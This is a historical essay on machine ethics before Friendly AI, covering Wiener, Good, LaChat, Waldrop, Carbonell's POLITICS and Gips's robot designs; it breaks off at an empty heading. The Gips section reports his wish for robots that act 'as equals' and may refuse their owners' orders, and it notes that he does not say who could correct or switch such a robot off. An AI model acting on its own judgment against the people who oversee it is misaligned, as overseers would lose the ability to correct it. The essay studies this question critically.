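# Machine ethics before Friendly AI: writings from 1987 to 2000

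## Ethical machines and Friendly AI: the terms and the earlier writing

Machine ethics is the study of how machines themselves could act on moral principles or values. Many readers now meet the subject through writers who expect artificial intelligence to overtake human intelligence, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. But between 1987 and 2000, a science journalist, several computer scientists, an information-systems scholar and three philosophers outside his circle also wrote about giving machines values or moral constraints. Whether the two groups reached the problem separately depends on when they wrote and who had read whom, and also on some writing older than either group.

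Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) presents the idea at nearly book length. The Singularity Institute launched that version on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. The website KurzweilAI.net had published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), on 3 May. An author who published before 2001 cannot have drawn on the finished text, but could have drawn on earlier writing by singularitarians, who expect machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and work to bring that about or to shape it.

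Computer ethics, a different field, is the study of how people ought to build and use computers. It covers questions such as whether a hospital may sell its patients' records, while machine ethics covers whether a program that allocates hospital beds could itself weigh one patient's need against another's. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum traces thinking about the ethics of computing to Norbert Wiener in the 1940s. Wiener was a mathematician who worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and, with colleagues, founded cybernetics, the science of information feedback systems. He also belongs to the history of machine ethics, as explained below.

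### Asimov's laws and the theories behind them

Nearly everyone who wrote about moral machines in this period had to deal with a piece of fiction. Isaac Asimov stated his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround", published in 1942. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders that humans give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
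3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The laws are listed in order of priority. A robot ordered to strike a bystander must refuse, because the First Law outranks the Second, but a robot ordered to walk into a furnace must obey, because the Second outranks the Third. Asimov based many of his plots on cases in which the laws go wrong, and it would be a mistake to read him as recommending them to engineers.

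Knowing the main ethical theories helps show what kind of thing the laws are. Suppose a patient is dying and asks a nurse whether he is.

A consequentialist theory judges an action by its results. A consequentialist nurse would ask whether the truth will do more good than a lie, counting the patient's distress, his chance to settle his affairs, and the damage to trust if he discovers the lie. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, is associated with Jeremy Bentham. Its followers aim for the greatest total well-being. The theory appeals to programmers because it turns a moral question into a calculation, but the calculation is hard. In his 1986 article *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Michael LaChat asked how a robot could put goods with no common measure on a single scale, and how long it should spend working out consequences before acting.

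A deontological theory judges an action by rules or duties, whatever its results. Immanuel Kant, the usual example, held that people must treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means, and a nurse who follows him will not lie even to spare pain. Rules are easy to write down, but they can conflict. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, addressed this with the idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. His list includes keeping promises, telling the truth, making reparation, justice, gratitude, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross held that the duty to avoid harm is in general stricter than the duty to do good. Beyond that he gave no fixed ranking and left the verdict in a particular case to the judgement of the person facing it, so a programmer would still lack a procedure for reaching that verdict.

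Virtue-based theories, which go back to Aristotle, begin with character. The nurse asks what an honest and kind person would do at this bedside, rather than adding up results or consulting a rule, and she may find a way of telling the truth that no rule describes. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as they acquire skills. On this view, the builder of a moral machine would have to think about its training and experience, since a list of commands would be at best a start.

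### A machine with the wrong purpose

Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published a version of it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he criticized a belief he had met among the public that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

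Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to examine the record of past games, and adjusts its weights to those that would have best fitted the won games. Wiener reported that such programs could outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. The programmer had chosen the factors but no longer knew how the machine combined them or what it would do next.

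Wiener thought two dangers followed. One is that a machine may act so fast that a person who is able to switch it off does not learn in time that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because his body sends him no information about its position. He gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output, and who goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

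The other danger is giving the machine the wrong goal. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He recalled old tales of magic that grants wishes literally, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

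That is very close to the problem that later writers on Friendly AI took up. On LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* expresses surprise at how strongly passages in Wiener's essay overlap with the site's own discussions of AI risk. This suggests that at least one reader from that community had not thought of Wiener as a predecessor.

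Still, Wiener did not propose machine ethics as defined above, since he did not suggest that a machine should hold moral principles or reason with them. He argued instead that people's understanding of the machines had to keep pace with the machines' performance. He also doubted that a servant could be both safe and clever, because people want a slave to be intelligent and submissive, and complete intelligence and complete submission do not go together. In a passage of his 1956 autobiography, reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity about the new techniques because he believed he might have a duty to warn others.

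### Good on runaway intelligence and on ethical machines

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a short 1962 piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they would then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. At that point, he wrote, science would develop explosively. A note to that sentence cites a 1951 journal item and a report he had written for IBM in 1959, so the idea was not new to him.

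The better-known statement came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

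The inference has a gap because the definition implies only that the machine could make some improvement on human designs, not that each further improvement will be as easy as the last. If the difficulty rises fast enough, the process slows down instead of exploding. Good was aware of a similar problem. In the 1962 piece he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and in a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, but he thought the odds were against a ceiling.

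Good wrote less about values. He said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But if people need the machine's advice to control it, it must already be well disposed towards them before they can control it, and Good did not explain how they would arrange that. He came closest in 1962, when he wrote of machines "properly 'motivated'" and considered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might have feelings after all. The danger he singled out then was conflict between rival machines, and his solution was a single oracle under the control of the United Nations.

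By 1965 he had a longer list of worries. He put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated worth to the world, but was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He worried that people might become redundant, that a machine might feel pain, and that it might be wrong to dismantle an obsolete one. But he gave these points only a paragraph, and most of the paper is about neural networks and the theory of meaning. He opened it by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

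Good's third contribution is "Ethical Machines", a short paper from 1982. The interpretation of the phrase that mattered most to him was a machine that could generalise from the existing literature on ethics, infer one or more consistent ethical systems from it and work out their consequences. He thought an ultraintelligent machine should be able to do this, and he counted this as a reason not to fear one. This is machine ethics in the full sense, and it gives the 1965 proviso some of the support it had lacked, but not enough. A machine might work out what a consistent ethical system requires without being inclined to act on it, just as a historian can work out what a Stoic would do without being inclined to do the same.

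Good therefore belongs to both histories, because he made the argument for runaway machine intelligence and was also an early writer on machines that reason about ethics. Singularitarians have always acknowledged the argument. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, one of their founding texts, from 1993, quotes the 1965 passage at length, including the proviso about docility. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, also quotes the passage but stops at "the last invention that man need ever make", just before the proviso. The omission is odd because MIRI's whole subject is what the proviso leaves unexplained.

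### Whether a machine could be moral

LaChat, who taught at the Methodist Theological School in Ohio, published his article in the summer of 1986 in *AI Magazine*, a periodical for AI researchers. He had come to the topic by teaching a course on minds, machines and morals with a mathematician at St. John's University in Minnesota. He was rather dubious about the course at first, but found that it made students think well about ethics whether or not anyone ever built the machines.

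LaChat concentrated on what he called a personal AI, one with the self-awareness and command of language expected of a person. He thought it possible in principle, because the usual objections assume a soul or a mind that can exist without a brain, and he saw no evidence for either. But he questioned whether anyone should build it. Medical codes written after the Nazi experiments forbid, or nearly forbid, experiments that carry risk for the subject and no benefit to him. A personal AI does not exist before the experiment that creates it, so the experiment cannot treat it, and the only benefit it could receive is conscious life of unknown quality. LaChat rejected the reply that parents take the same gamble with every child, partly because people have long experience of having healthy children and none of raising machines, and partly because the species needs children to survive and does not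 need AI. He therefore judged the project immoral on the face of it, though he allowed that it might become legitimate if its builders could guarantee a sound birth.

LaChat and Good contradict each other on the point about survival. LaChat shows no sign of knowing this, and his references include Wiener and Asimov but not Good.

In the last part of the article, LaChat asked whether such a machine could itself be moral. He set free will aside because he saw little practical difference between believing that people have it and believing that they do not. He found emotion a harder problem. He borrowed the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal moral judge, who knows all the relevant facts, can vividly imagine how everyone concerned feels, and is free of bias and disturbing passion. An unemotional machine might do better than a human on facts, bias and passion. It is less clear whether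 it could imagine how others feel, and LaChat said only that he saw no reason in principle why it could not.

LaChat then went through Asimov's Three Laws, seven years before Roger Clarke's fuller treatment. He noticed that the First Law joins a duty not to harm with a duty to prevent harm, and that these conflict when a robot must either injure one person or let another come to harm. The duty to prevent harm also has no obvious limit, so it might require every robot to go to whichever country has the most suffering. If the robot is a person, the Second Law makes it a slave. The Third Law removes the difference between duty and heroism. We praise a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades and do not blame one who stays where he is, but a robot under Asimov's laws would have no choice. LaChat suspected that no ranking of principles could do justice to moral choice, and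 that a sufficiently self-aware machine might pick its own rules by trial and error, but he offered no design.

### What the earlier writing leaves for 1987

Concern about machine values began before 1987. In 1960 Wiener described a machine pursuing the wrong goal, in 1982 Good used the phrase "ethical machines", and in 1986 LaChat criticised the Three Laws in a journal that AI researchers read. But none of the three set out a programme of research into how engineers should build moral principles into the machines of their own day, and LaChat complained that philosophical and theological ethicists had, with a few exceptions, been silent on AI.

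His complaint also bears on how to read the later authors. LaChat wrote about the morality of machines four years after Good and did not cite him. He may have heard of Good, but his example shows that a writer could come to the subject from medical ethics and theology without visibly drawing on the argument about runaway intelligence.

Good makes the other half of the comparison harder, because his 1965 argument was in print decades before there was a singularitarian movement. An author of the 1990s who mentions machines that design better machines may have taken the idea from Vinge, directly from Good, or from science fiction, and the shared theme alone isn't enough to tell which. "Independent" can therefore mean only independent of the singularitarians, since every author had predecessors by 1987.

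## Waldrop's 1987 call for a theory of machine ethics

M. Mitchell Waldrop, a physicist by training, reported on artificial intelligence for *Science* during the field's commercial boom in the 1980s. He surveyed the subject for general readers in *Man-made minds* (1987), and *AI Magazine* ran an excerpt that year as *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987). In it he suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". The magazine had published LaChat's article the summer before. LaChat had mostly asked whether anyone should build a machine that was a person, while Waldrop wanted people to start thinking about the values of the machines they were going to build anyway.

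Contemporaries don't seem to have thought of the book as a work on ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for The Scientist, King read it as a summary of the long dispute over whether AI is possible. UNESCO's catalogue files *Man-made minds* under ten headings, including industrial robots, military strategy and problem solving, but not under ethics.

### From public fears to machine values

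Waldrop's interest in the question goes back at least to 1984, when he sat on a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The transcript came out as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The panel discussed the danger of an "AI Winter", in which funders would abandon the field once it failed to meet inflated expectations. Waldrop represented the press.

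Waldrop had just come from a seminar that Asimov organised every year in New York State. The topic that year was AI, and people from all walks of life spent several days drawing up a "human impact statement" for it, with Waldrop and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the experts. Waldrop thought the result was both silly and serious, but he learned a lot about what worried people. They feared that computers would erode their freedom and privacy. They also feared that machines would take their jobs and leave them superfluous, which Waldrop called the "Frankenstein Anxiety". Another fear was becoming cogs in a society run by rigid, powerful computers.

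He told the researchers that these fears were not groundless. They could not blame factory job losses on robotics alone, he said, because AI researchers were designing the robots' vision systems. Expert programs would put some professionals out of work, at least for a time. Governments and credit card companies could use large databases to violate people's privacy, and a language program could conceivably monitor telephone calls. If the public expected physicists to be concerned about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he said, it could reasonably expect AI researchers to be concerned about the human impact of their work. He wanted sober thought rather than leftist rhetoric, and he wanted the field as a whole to take some kind of position.

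None of the four panellists who spoke after him took up the suggestion in their opening remarks. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and said the opinion to worry about was big business's. The others talked mainly about funding and what AI systems could realistically do.

Most of what Waldrop raised in 1984 is computer ethics, but one worry he reported is closer to machine ethics. People at the seminar had asked who would write the programs that taught their children, because whoever wrote them would influence what the children learned and how they thought. A teaching program can pass on its author's values even when the author is absent. Waldrop's 1987 argument begins from a more general version of this idea.

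### The argument for choosing values deliberately

The excerpt opens with Waldrop's account of how the young Asimov grew tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and began to write about robots that behave as their engineers built them to behave. Waldrop quotes Asimov's description of them as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He presents the Three Laws as engineering safeguards imprinted on each robot's brain. This description is generous, since the laws go wrong in so many of Asimov's plots, but it brings out the point that mattered for Waldrop's purpose, that somebody deliberately chose the robots' values and built them in.

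Waldrop himself argues that intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions and purposes, whether or not their programmers intend it. He concludes that as computers and robots become more intelligent, people must think carefully and explicitly about what those values are. He suggests that they may need a theory and practice of machine ethics, in the spirit of the Three Laws.

The starting point, that machines embody values, is easy to accept if "embody" means only that design choices have moral effects. For example, a program for teaching history that marks pupils on dates and never on interpretation treats dates as the important part of history, even if its author chose them only because they were easy to mark. But a speed bump embodies values in the same sense, and the remedy in both cases is for the designer to think harder about the design, which is still computer ethics. A theory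 of machine ethics becomes necessary when a machine itself has to decide cases that its designer did not foresee.

Waldrop's point about increasing intelligence partly fills this gap, if people hand over more decisions to machines as the machines improve. He could also have used Wiener's example of checkers programs that their own programmers no longer fully understood. A designer who doesn't fully understand a program cannot check every choice in advance, and so has a better reason to want the machine itself to respect certain values.

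The argument applies to a computer of modest ability as soon as someone relies on its decisions. It doesn't depend on a machine that surpasses human intelligence, let alone an intelligence explosion.

### Ranked goals in Carbonell's POLITICS

Waldrop did not have a design of his own, but he thought Jaime Carbonell's model of subjective understanding offered "a glimmer" of how computers might make ethical choices. Carbonell developed the model in his 1979 Yale dissertation under Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson, and published a revised version as *Subjective Understanding* (Carbonell, 1981). It is based on the idea that people with different beliefs and aims can understand the same report differently. Carbonell's program POLITICS imitated this for news about international affairs.

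Abelson had tried something similar in the 1960s with a program that became known as the "ideology machine". It stored the beliefs of a committed cold warrior and used them to evaluate new claims. Grand Text Auto (2008), a group blog on computer narrative and games, lists some of the statements that the program's format could represent. They include standard cold war opinions ("Russia controls Cuba's subversion of Latin America"), facts (Adlai Stevenson ran for president) and absurdities (the conservative Republican Barry Goldwater believed in socialism).

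The ideology machine's weakness was that it contained very little knowledge of the physical world. In an example that Abelson made well known, the program could infer that because Latin American radicals had thrown eggs at Richard Nixon, Fidel Castro might throw eggs at Taiwan. The political categories match well enough, since in each case a left-wing actor attacks a target on the American side, but the program had no information to rule out throwing an egg across the Pacific. Schank and Abelson later developed ways to represent everyday knowledge about plans, goals and familiar situations, and Carbonell built POLITICS on that work.

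POLITICS translated a sentence about a political event into a formal representation of its meaning. It then used stored knowledge to infer what the people or governments involved were trying to achieve and what they might do next. It could answer questions about the event and suggest how the United States should respond. The program represented an ideology as a tree of goals, with links showing which goals helped to achieve others and which goals were more important. A user could replace one ideology with another without changing the rest of the program.

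One of Carbonell's examples was the news that the US Congress had voted to fund the Trident, a nuclear missile submarine. In the conservative ideology, containing communism was a leading goal, and a strong American military served it. The submarine would strengthen the military, so the program could link the vote to that goal and counted the vote as good. The liberal ideology put more weight on avoiding war. Under that ideology, the submarine was a further step in an arms race, and negotiating with the Soviet Union was a better policy.

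The two versions agreed on what Congress had done. A new weapon can serve one goal and endanger another, and the ranking of goals determined which effect the program gave more weight. The program also concentrated on inferences that bore on the ideology's goals. Waldrop singled out this feature when he wrote that hierarchies of goals would guide a program's reasoning in certain directions and not in others.

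A simple list of goals is not enough to model international politics, because other countries pursue goals of their own. Most earlier models of human decision-making had dealt with someone solving a problem or with the plans of characters in a story. Carbonell added what he called counterplanning strategies, for situations in which several parties try to block one another's plans while advancing their own. To use them, the program needed some account of what the opponent wanted. An ideology in POLITICS therefore included beliefs about the Soviet Union's goals as well as a ranking of American ones, and a conservative and a liberal could differ over either.

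### From political goals to ethical ones

A tree of ranked goals could represent morality instead of politics. In principle, a programmer could replace containing communism with avoiding harm, and military strength with honesty or keeping promises. The program would then trace a proposed action to the moral goals it served or damaged. Asimov's laws already have roughly this form.

Such a design would also suit Waldrop's call for people to choose a machine's values explicitly, because a goal tree sets the values down in one place, where other people can read, debate and change them. A moral goal in the tree could influence which plans the program considered, as the political goals did in POLITICS. That would be an improvement on a list of forbidden acts that the program consulted only after it had decided what to do.

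Waldrop thought that the hard part, "as always", would be saying precisely what the ethical concepts ought to be. Carbonell could do a lot with a rough rule that new weapons increase military strength, but there is no comparable rule for harm. A surgeon's knife injures the patient, but we don't usually say that a successful operation harmed him. A lie he never discovers may wrong him without causing him pain. A programmer has to decide which concepts belong in the tree, then give the machine a way to distinguish such cases. Even a good definition of harm will give foolish results in a program that lacks basic knowledge of knives, lies and oceans, a difficulty illustrated by Abelson's eggs.

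Ranking the goals also seems to me harder than Waldrop allowed. If the order is strict, the slightest gain to a higher goal outweighs any loss to a lower one, so a robot that ranked preventing injury above keeping promises would break any promise to save someone from a scratch. Ross avoided this by giving his duties no fixed order. A designer could replace the ranking with weights, but would then have to specify how serious an injury must be to justify breaking a given promise.

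POLITICS could reason as a conservative in one run and as a liberal in the next, which suggests that it held neither view. It did show that a set of goals can steer a program's inferences, but not which goals are the right ones. The same machinery would have worked with a cruel morality as easily as with a kind one. Carbonell had supplied the program's goals himself. He later titled a conference paper *Where Do Goals Come From* (Carbonell, 1982), but for Waldrop's purposes, people would still have to supply the goals.

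### Explaining right and wrong to a Martian

Waldrop also thought that trying to develop machine ethics would be worthwhile for its own sake. Trying to give computers intelligence had forced people to look closely at what intelligence is, and he argued that trying to build ethical machines would likewise make them re-examine their own ideas of right and wrong.

Waldrop knew that religion and philosophy had been doing this for millennia, but he thought it was new to have to explain ourselves "to an entity that knows nothing about us". When one person tells another not to be cruel, both already have many examples in mind, and neither needs to define the word. A computer has no such background. Waldrop compared it to the proverbial Martian, and also to a mirror, because the more we have to explain to it, the more we may understand about ourselves.

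The seminar in New York State may have encouraged him in this. He had noticed there that education interested people most, followed by what AI was revealing about how humans think. LaChat had drawn a similar lesson from his course on minds and machines.

I find this the more secure of Waldrop's two reasons, because it depends only on the attempt exposing something vague in our ideas, which even a failed attempt can do. A programmer who tries to define harm and finds that the definition includes surgery has learned that harm is more than damage to the body. Machine ethicists in the 2000s added that a machine can follow an ethical theory consistently, and so reveal consequences that the theory's supporters had not noticed. But a programmer may settle for a definition because the computer can apply it, as the author of the history program settled for dates, and then the programmer learns more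 about the computer than about ethics.

### Did Waldrop coin the term?

Writers now commonly credit Waldrop with coining "machine ethics" in this article. An older copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics* says only that the first use of the term "seems to be" his, and later writers dropped the hedge without any obvious new evidence.

Waldrop may not have been the first to use the phrase "machine ethics". I know of no earlier use in this sense, but the phrase consists of two ordinary words, and someone else could easily have put them together in a lecture, a newsletter or a forgotten conference paper. Good had called his 1982 paper "Ethical Machines", which is close in wording and even closer in subject. Waldrop did not claim to have invented the phrase. He introduced it with "perhaps" and explained it with little more than the reference to Asimov's laws. His article was an excerpt from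 a book published the same year, so the phrase may have appeared in print there first.

Using the phrase first is different from founding a field, which needs people who see themselves as working on the same questions and who read and criticise one another's answers. The older Wikipedia article says that the AAAI Fall 2005 Symposium on Machine Ethics delineated the field, eighteen years after Waldrop wrote. He had given reasons for starting such work and pointed to a program that might help, but he was a reporter and left others to build the field.

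## Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot", 1991 and 1995

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, asked what top-level instructions a robot should have once it can move about freely. He reviewed the main kinds of ethical theory to see which of them a programmer could use. He did not build anything, and he described the paper as speculative.

Gips presented the first version of "Towards the Ethical Robot" in May 1991 at a workshop in Perdido Key, Florida, on "android epistemology", roughly the theory of what humanlike machines could know. Dietrich and Downes (1992) report in *The Second International Workshop on Human and Machine Cognition* that the meeting ran from 9 to 11 May and admitted only 40 researchers, mainly from computer science, philosophy and psychology. An expanded version appeared in *Android epistemology* (1995), published by AAAI Press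 and MIT Press, alongside chapters by Herbert Simon, Margaret Boden and Marvin Minsky.

Vinge's essay on the singularity appeared in 1993, so Gips could have read it before the 1995 book went to press, but he probably did not use it. The newest works he cites in his typescript of the expanded version are from 1991. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted the paper as *Towards the Ethical Robot* (2011) in their anthology on machine ethics, with a slightly different opening and a few more references. The additions include works by Derek Parfit and Robert Nozick and two books on computers and law. The only one newer than 1991 is a note that another speaker's paper had also come out in the 1995 book. Gips seems to have settled the substance of his argument in 1991 or soon after.

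### "Laws for slaves"

Gips begins with Asimov's Three Laws. He sets aside the question of how to implement them, joking that Asimov's robots have "positronic brains", and rejects them as "laws for slaves". He wants robots to behave "more like equals, more like ethical people".

Gips does not argue for this further. LaChat had made a similar complaint about the Second Law in 1986, but only for a robot that is a person. If a robot is not a person, its obedience wrongs nobody. Gips doesn't claim that robots are persons, and later in the paper he lists whether they are as an open question.

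A better reason to reject the laws is that a robot can follow them and still behave badly. Suppose an owner tells his robot to starve the dog. No human comes to harm, so the Second Law requires the robot to obey. A decent person would refuse, for reasons that are not in the Three Laws. Gips wants robots that act like ethical people, and such a robot would also refuse, even if robots have no rights.

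But a robot that behaves as an equal may refuse orders that its owner thinks reasonable. Wiener had doubted that a servant could be both intelligent and submissive, and Gips in effect gives up submission. He does not discuss who would correct the robot, or switch it off, if its ethics were mistaken. A reviewer in the Dutch magazine Mediamatic complained that the 1995 book paid too little attention to how much autonomy people would grant machines and how much control they would give up, and the complaint applies to Gips's chapter.

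### A robot that calculates consequences

Gips remarks that people face only one question, which they answer over and over: what do I do now? A robot that answered it along consequentialist lines would need four things:

1. a description of the present situation
2. a generator of possible actions
3. a predictor of the situation that each action would bring about
4. an evaluation function, which scores how good a situation is.

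The robot then takes the action that leads to the highest score. For example, a robot might find an old man lying on his kitchen floor. It registers the man, the wet tiles and the telephone. It lists possible actions, such as lifting him, phoning for an ambulance, fetching a neighbour and doing nothing. It predicts that lifting him could make a broken hip worse, scores the likely results of each action, and phones for an ambulance because that scores highest.

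Wiener's checkers programs worked in much the same way. But in checkers everything except the evaluation is easy, because the rules determine which moves are legal and what the board will look like afterwards, while a kitchen has no such rules. Gips acknowledges that predicting what an action will do in the world is extremely difficult, but he treats this as a separate problem and calls the evaluation function the "ethical" component.

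That division is too neat, because no evaluation function can make up for a description that leaves out the old man's embarrassment or a generator that never produces the option of asking him what he wants. Gips also has the predictor return a single situation for each action, although lifting the man might help or hurt him. An uncertain robot would have to score each possible result and weight the scores by their probabilities, a step Gips does not include.

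For the evaluation itself, he says that consequentialist schemes generally have the form

Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* has in the situation, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. The robot multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. Much of the disagreement among consequentialists is then about the weights.

An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which Gips says makes the calculation easier but does not make the egoist likable. An ethical altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. The utilitarian ideal is the universalist, who weights everyone equally. Some critics object that equal weights can be unjust, since the largest total may come at the expense of a few unlucky people. Gips suggests that a designer could respond by giving higher weights to people who are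 worse off.

Gips gives no numbers, so the following example is not his. Someone must choose one of three actions, A, B and C, that affect only himself, a friend and a stranger. The brackets after each action show the well-being of the three people, in that order, if he takes that action.

| Weights (self, friend, stranger) | A (9, 1, 1) | B (3, 7, 2) | C (1, 4, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
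| Egoist (1, 0, 0) | 9 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Universalist (1, 1, 1) | 11 | 12 | 11 | B |
| Altruist (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 9 | 10 | C |
| Worse-off stranger counts double (1, 1, 2) | 12 | 14 | 17 | C |

Each action comes out best under some set of weights, even though the facts stay the same. Small differences in the weights can also change the choice. If the chooser and his friend each have a weight of 1, C overtakes B once the stranger's weight is a little over 1.25. A designer who wanted to favour the worse off would have to defend a particular figure, and it is hard to see what he could base it on.

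The last row also shows a weakness in Gips's suggestion about justice. He would set the weights by how well off people are now. The stranger starts out worst off, so he counts double, but C then leaves him the best off of the three, with 6, and the chooser with only 1. A designer who cared about the worst-off person *after* the action would pick B, where nobody falls below 2. Gips's formula can't capture that concern because its weights don't change with the results.

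Gips suspects that few people are universalists in practice. He asks whether you would sacrifice a close family member so that two strangers in a distant country could live. With equal weights the answer is yes, because two lives count for more than one. He suggests that most people may give more weight to those they know better. In the example, if the friend counts double, B still scores highest, with 19 against 15 for C and 12 for A. A household robot that favoured the family it lived with would be acting as people ordinarily do, but Gips does not say whether an ethical robot should do this.

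He also asks who counts as a person. People have at various times excluded women, strangers, foreigners, and members of other races and religions, and he also asks about people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. The answer can change the result as much as the weights can. If the chooser in the example is a robot, equal weights favour B when it counts as a person, but when it doesn't, its own well-being drops out of the sum and equal weights favour C, as they do for the altruist.

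Gips thinks consequentialism might at first look like the most "scientific" theory and the easiest to put into a robot. His main objection is "a tremendous problem of measurement". The robot has to predict people's well-being in numbers that it can add, or at least compare. Adding them makes sense only if a 4 for one person means the same as a 4 for another, and nobody has a way to measure whether it does.

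An error of measurement can do the same damage as a bad choice of weights. If the robot's method doubled every reading for the chooser, equal weights would give A 20, B 15 and C 12, and a robot meant to be a universalist would pick the egoist's action. The designer would not notice, since the weights would still be 1, 1, 1. It is also unclear what the numbers should measure. Bentham wanted to maximise pleasure and others have preferred happiness or well-being, and a robot built to maximise pleasure might keep a patient drowsy and contented when he would rather be alert.

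Engineers continued to pursue the idea. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey, lists a 2005 paper by Christopher Cloos on the "Utilibot", a project for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism.

### Gert's ten rules as a program

Gips thought deontological theories were more promising. His main example was the system in the philosopher Bernard Gert's 1988 book *Morality*. The first five of Gert's ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling people, and depriving them of freedom or pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty.

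Gips does not describe a program for these rules. The simplest program would generate possible actions as before, reject any that broke a rule, and leave the robot free to choose among the rest. These rules are less demanding than the weighted sum because most of them are prohibitions. An idle robot would comply with nearly all of them, but it would almost certainly fail to do the most good it could, as utilitarianism requires. The robot would still need to predict some consequences, because it cannot avoid causing pain without some idea of which actions hurt.

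Gert's list also suits Gips's wish for robots that behave as equals, because it contains no general rule of obedience. The closest is the rule about doing one's duty, which might include whatever job the owner has given the robot, but that rule does not automatically outrank the other nine.

Rules can conflict. Gips imagines a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. The simple program would reject both keeping the promise, because of the pain, and breaking it, because of the promise, so the robot would have no permitted action. Gips turns to Ross's prima facie duties, which explain how it can be right to break a promise but do not give a program a way to determine when it is.

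Gips also mentions that philosophers debate whether some conflicts have no solution, so that a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. If such dilemmas exist, a program that always finds one permissible action must get some cases wrong. A program that correctly found no permissible action would still have to choose what to do, since doing nothing is also a choice when someone needs help.

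Gert held that a person may break a rule only when "an impartial rational person can advocate that violating it be publicly allowed", and that anyone who breaks it otherwise may be punished. Because the permission is public, the impartial person must be willing to let everybody know that they, too, may break the rule in cases of this kind.

For example, suppose a robot has promised to tell a boy his exam result as soon as it arrives. The result comes during his grandmother's funeral, and he has failed. An impartial person could publicly allow everyone to delay keeping such a promise for an hour or two, but could not so easily allow everyone to break a promise whenever keeping it would disappoint someone, because nobody could then rely on a promise to deliver bad news.

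To apply the test, the robot would first have to decide what kind of case it was facing. It could describe the same delay as sparing a child at a funeral or as withholding news he had asked for, and the two descriptions might lead to different verdicts. It would then have to predict how people would behave if they all knew about the exception, and judge whether an impartial person would accept the result. Gips found Gert's method "reasonable but tough to implement", which seems fair, since it lists what a thoughtful person should consider but leaves out how to reason about it, which is most of what a programmer needs.

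A single rule would avoid conflicts between rules. Gips considers Kant's categorical imperative, which in its first form requires people to act only on a principle they could also want as a universal law. It rules out making promises one intends to break, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe a promise and the false ones would stop working. Gips asks whether all ten of Gert's rules follow from the imperative but doesn't try to derive them. He expects the imperative, too, would be hard to put into a reasoning system.

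He also reports that utilitarians sometimes treat moral rules as shortcuts for calculating consequences, and that deontologists deny this. The dispute matters to an engineer because, on the utilitarian view, a robot with a faster computer should rely less on the rules and calculate more. Deontologists would say the computer's speed makes no difference to whether the robot may deceive someone.

### Virtue and neural networks

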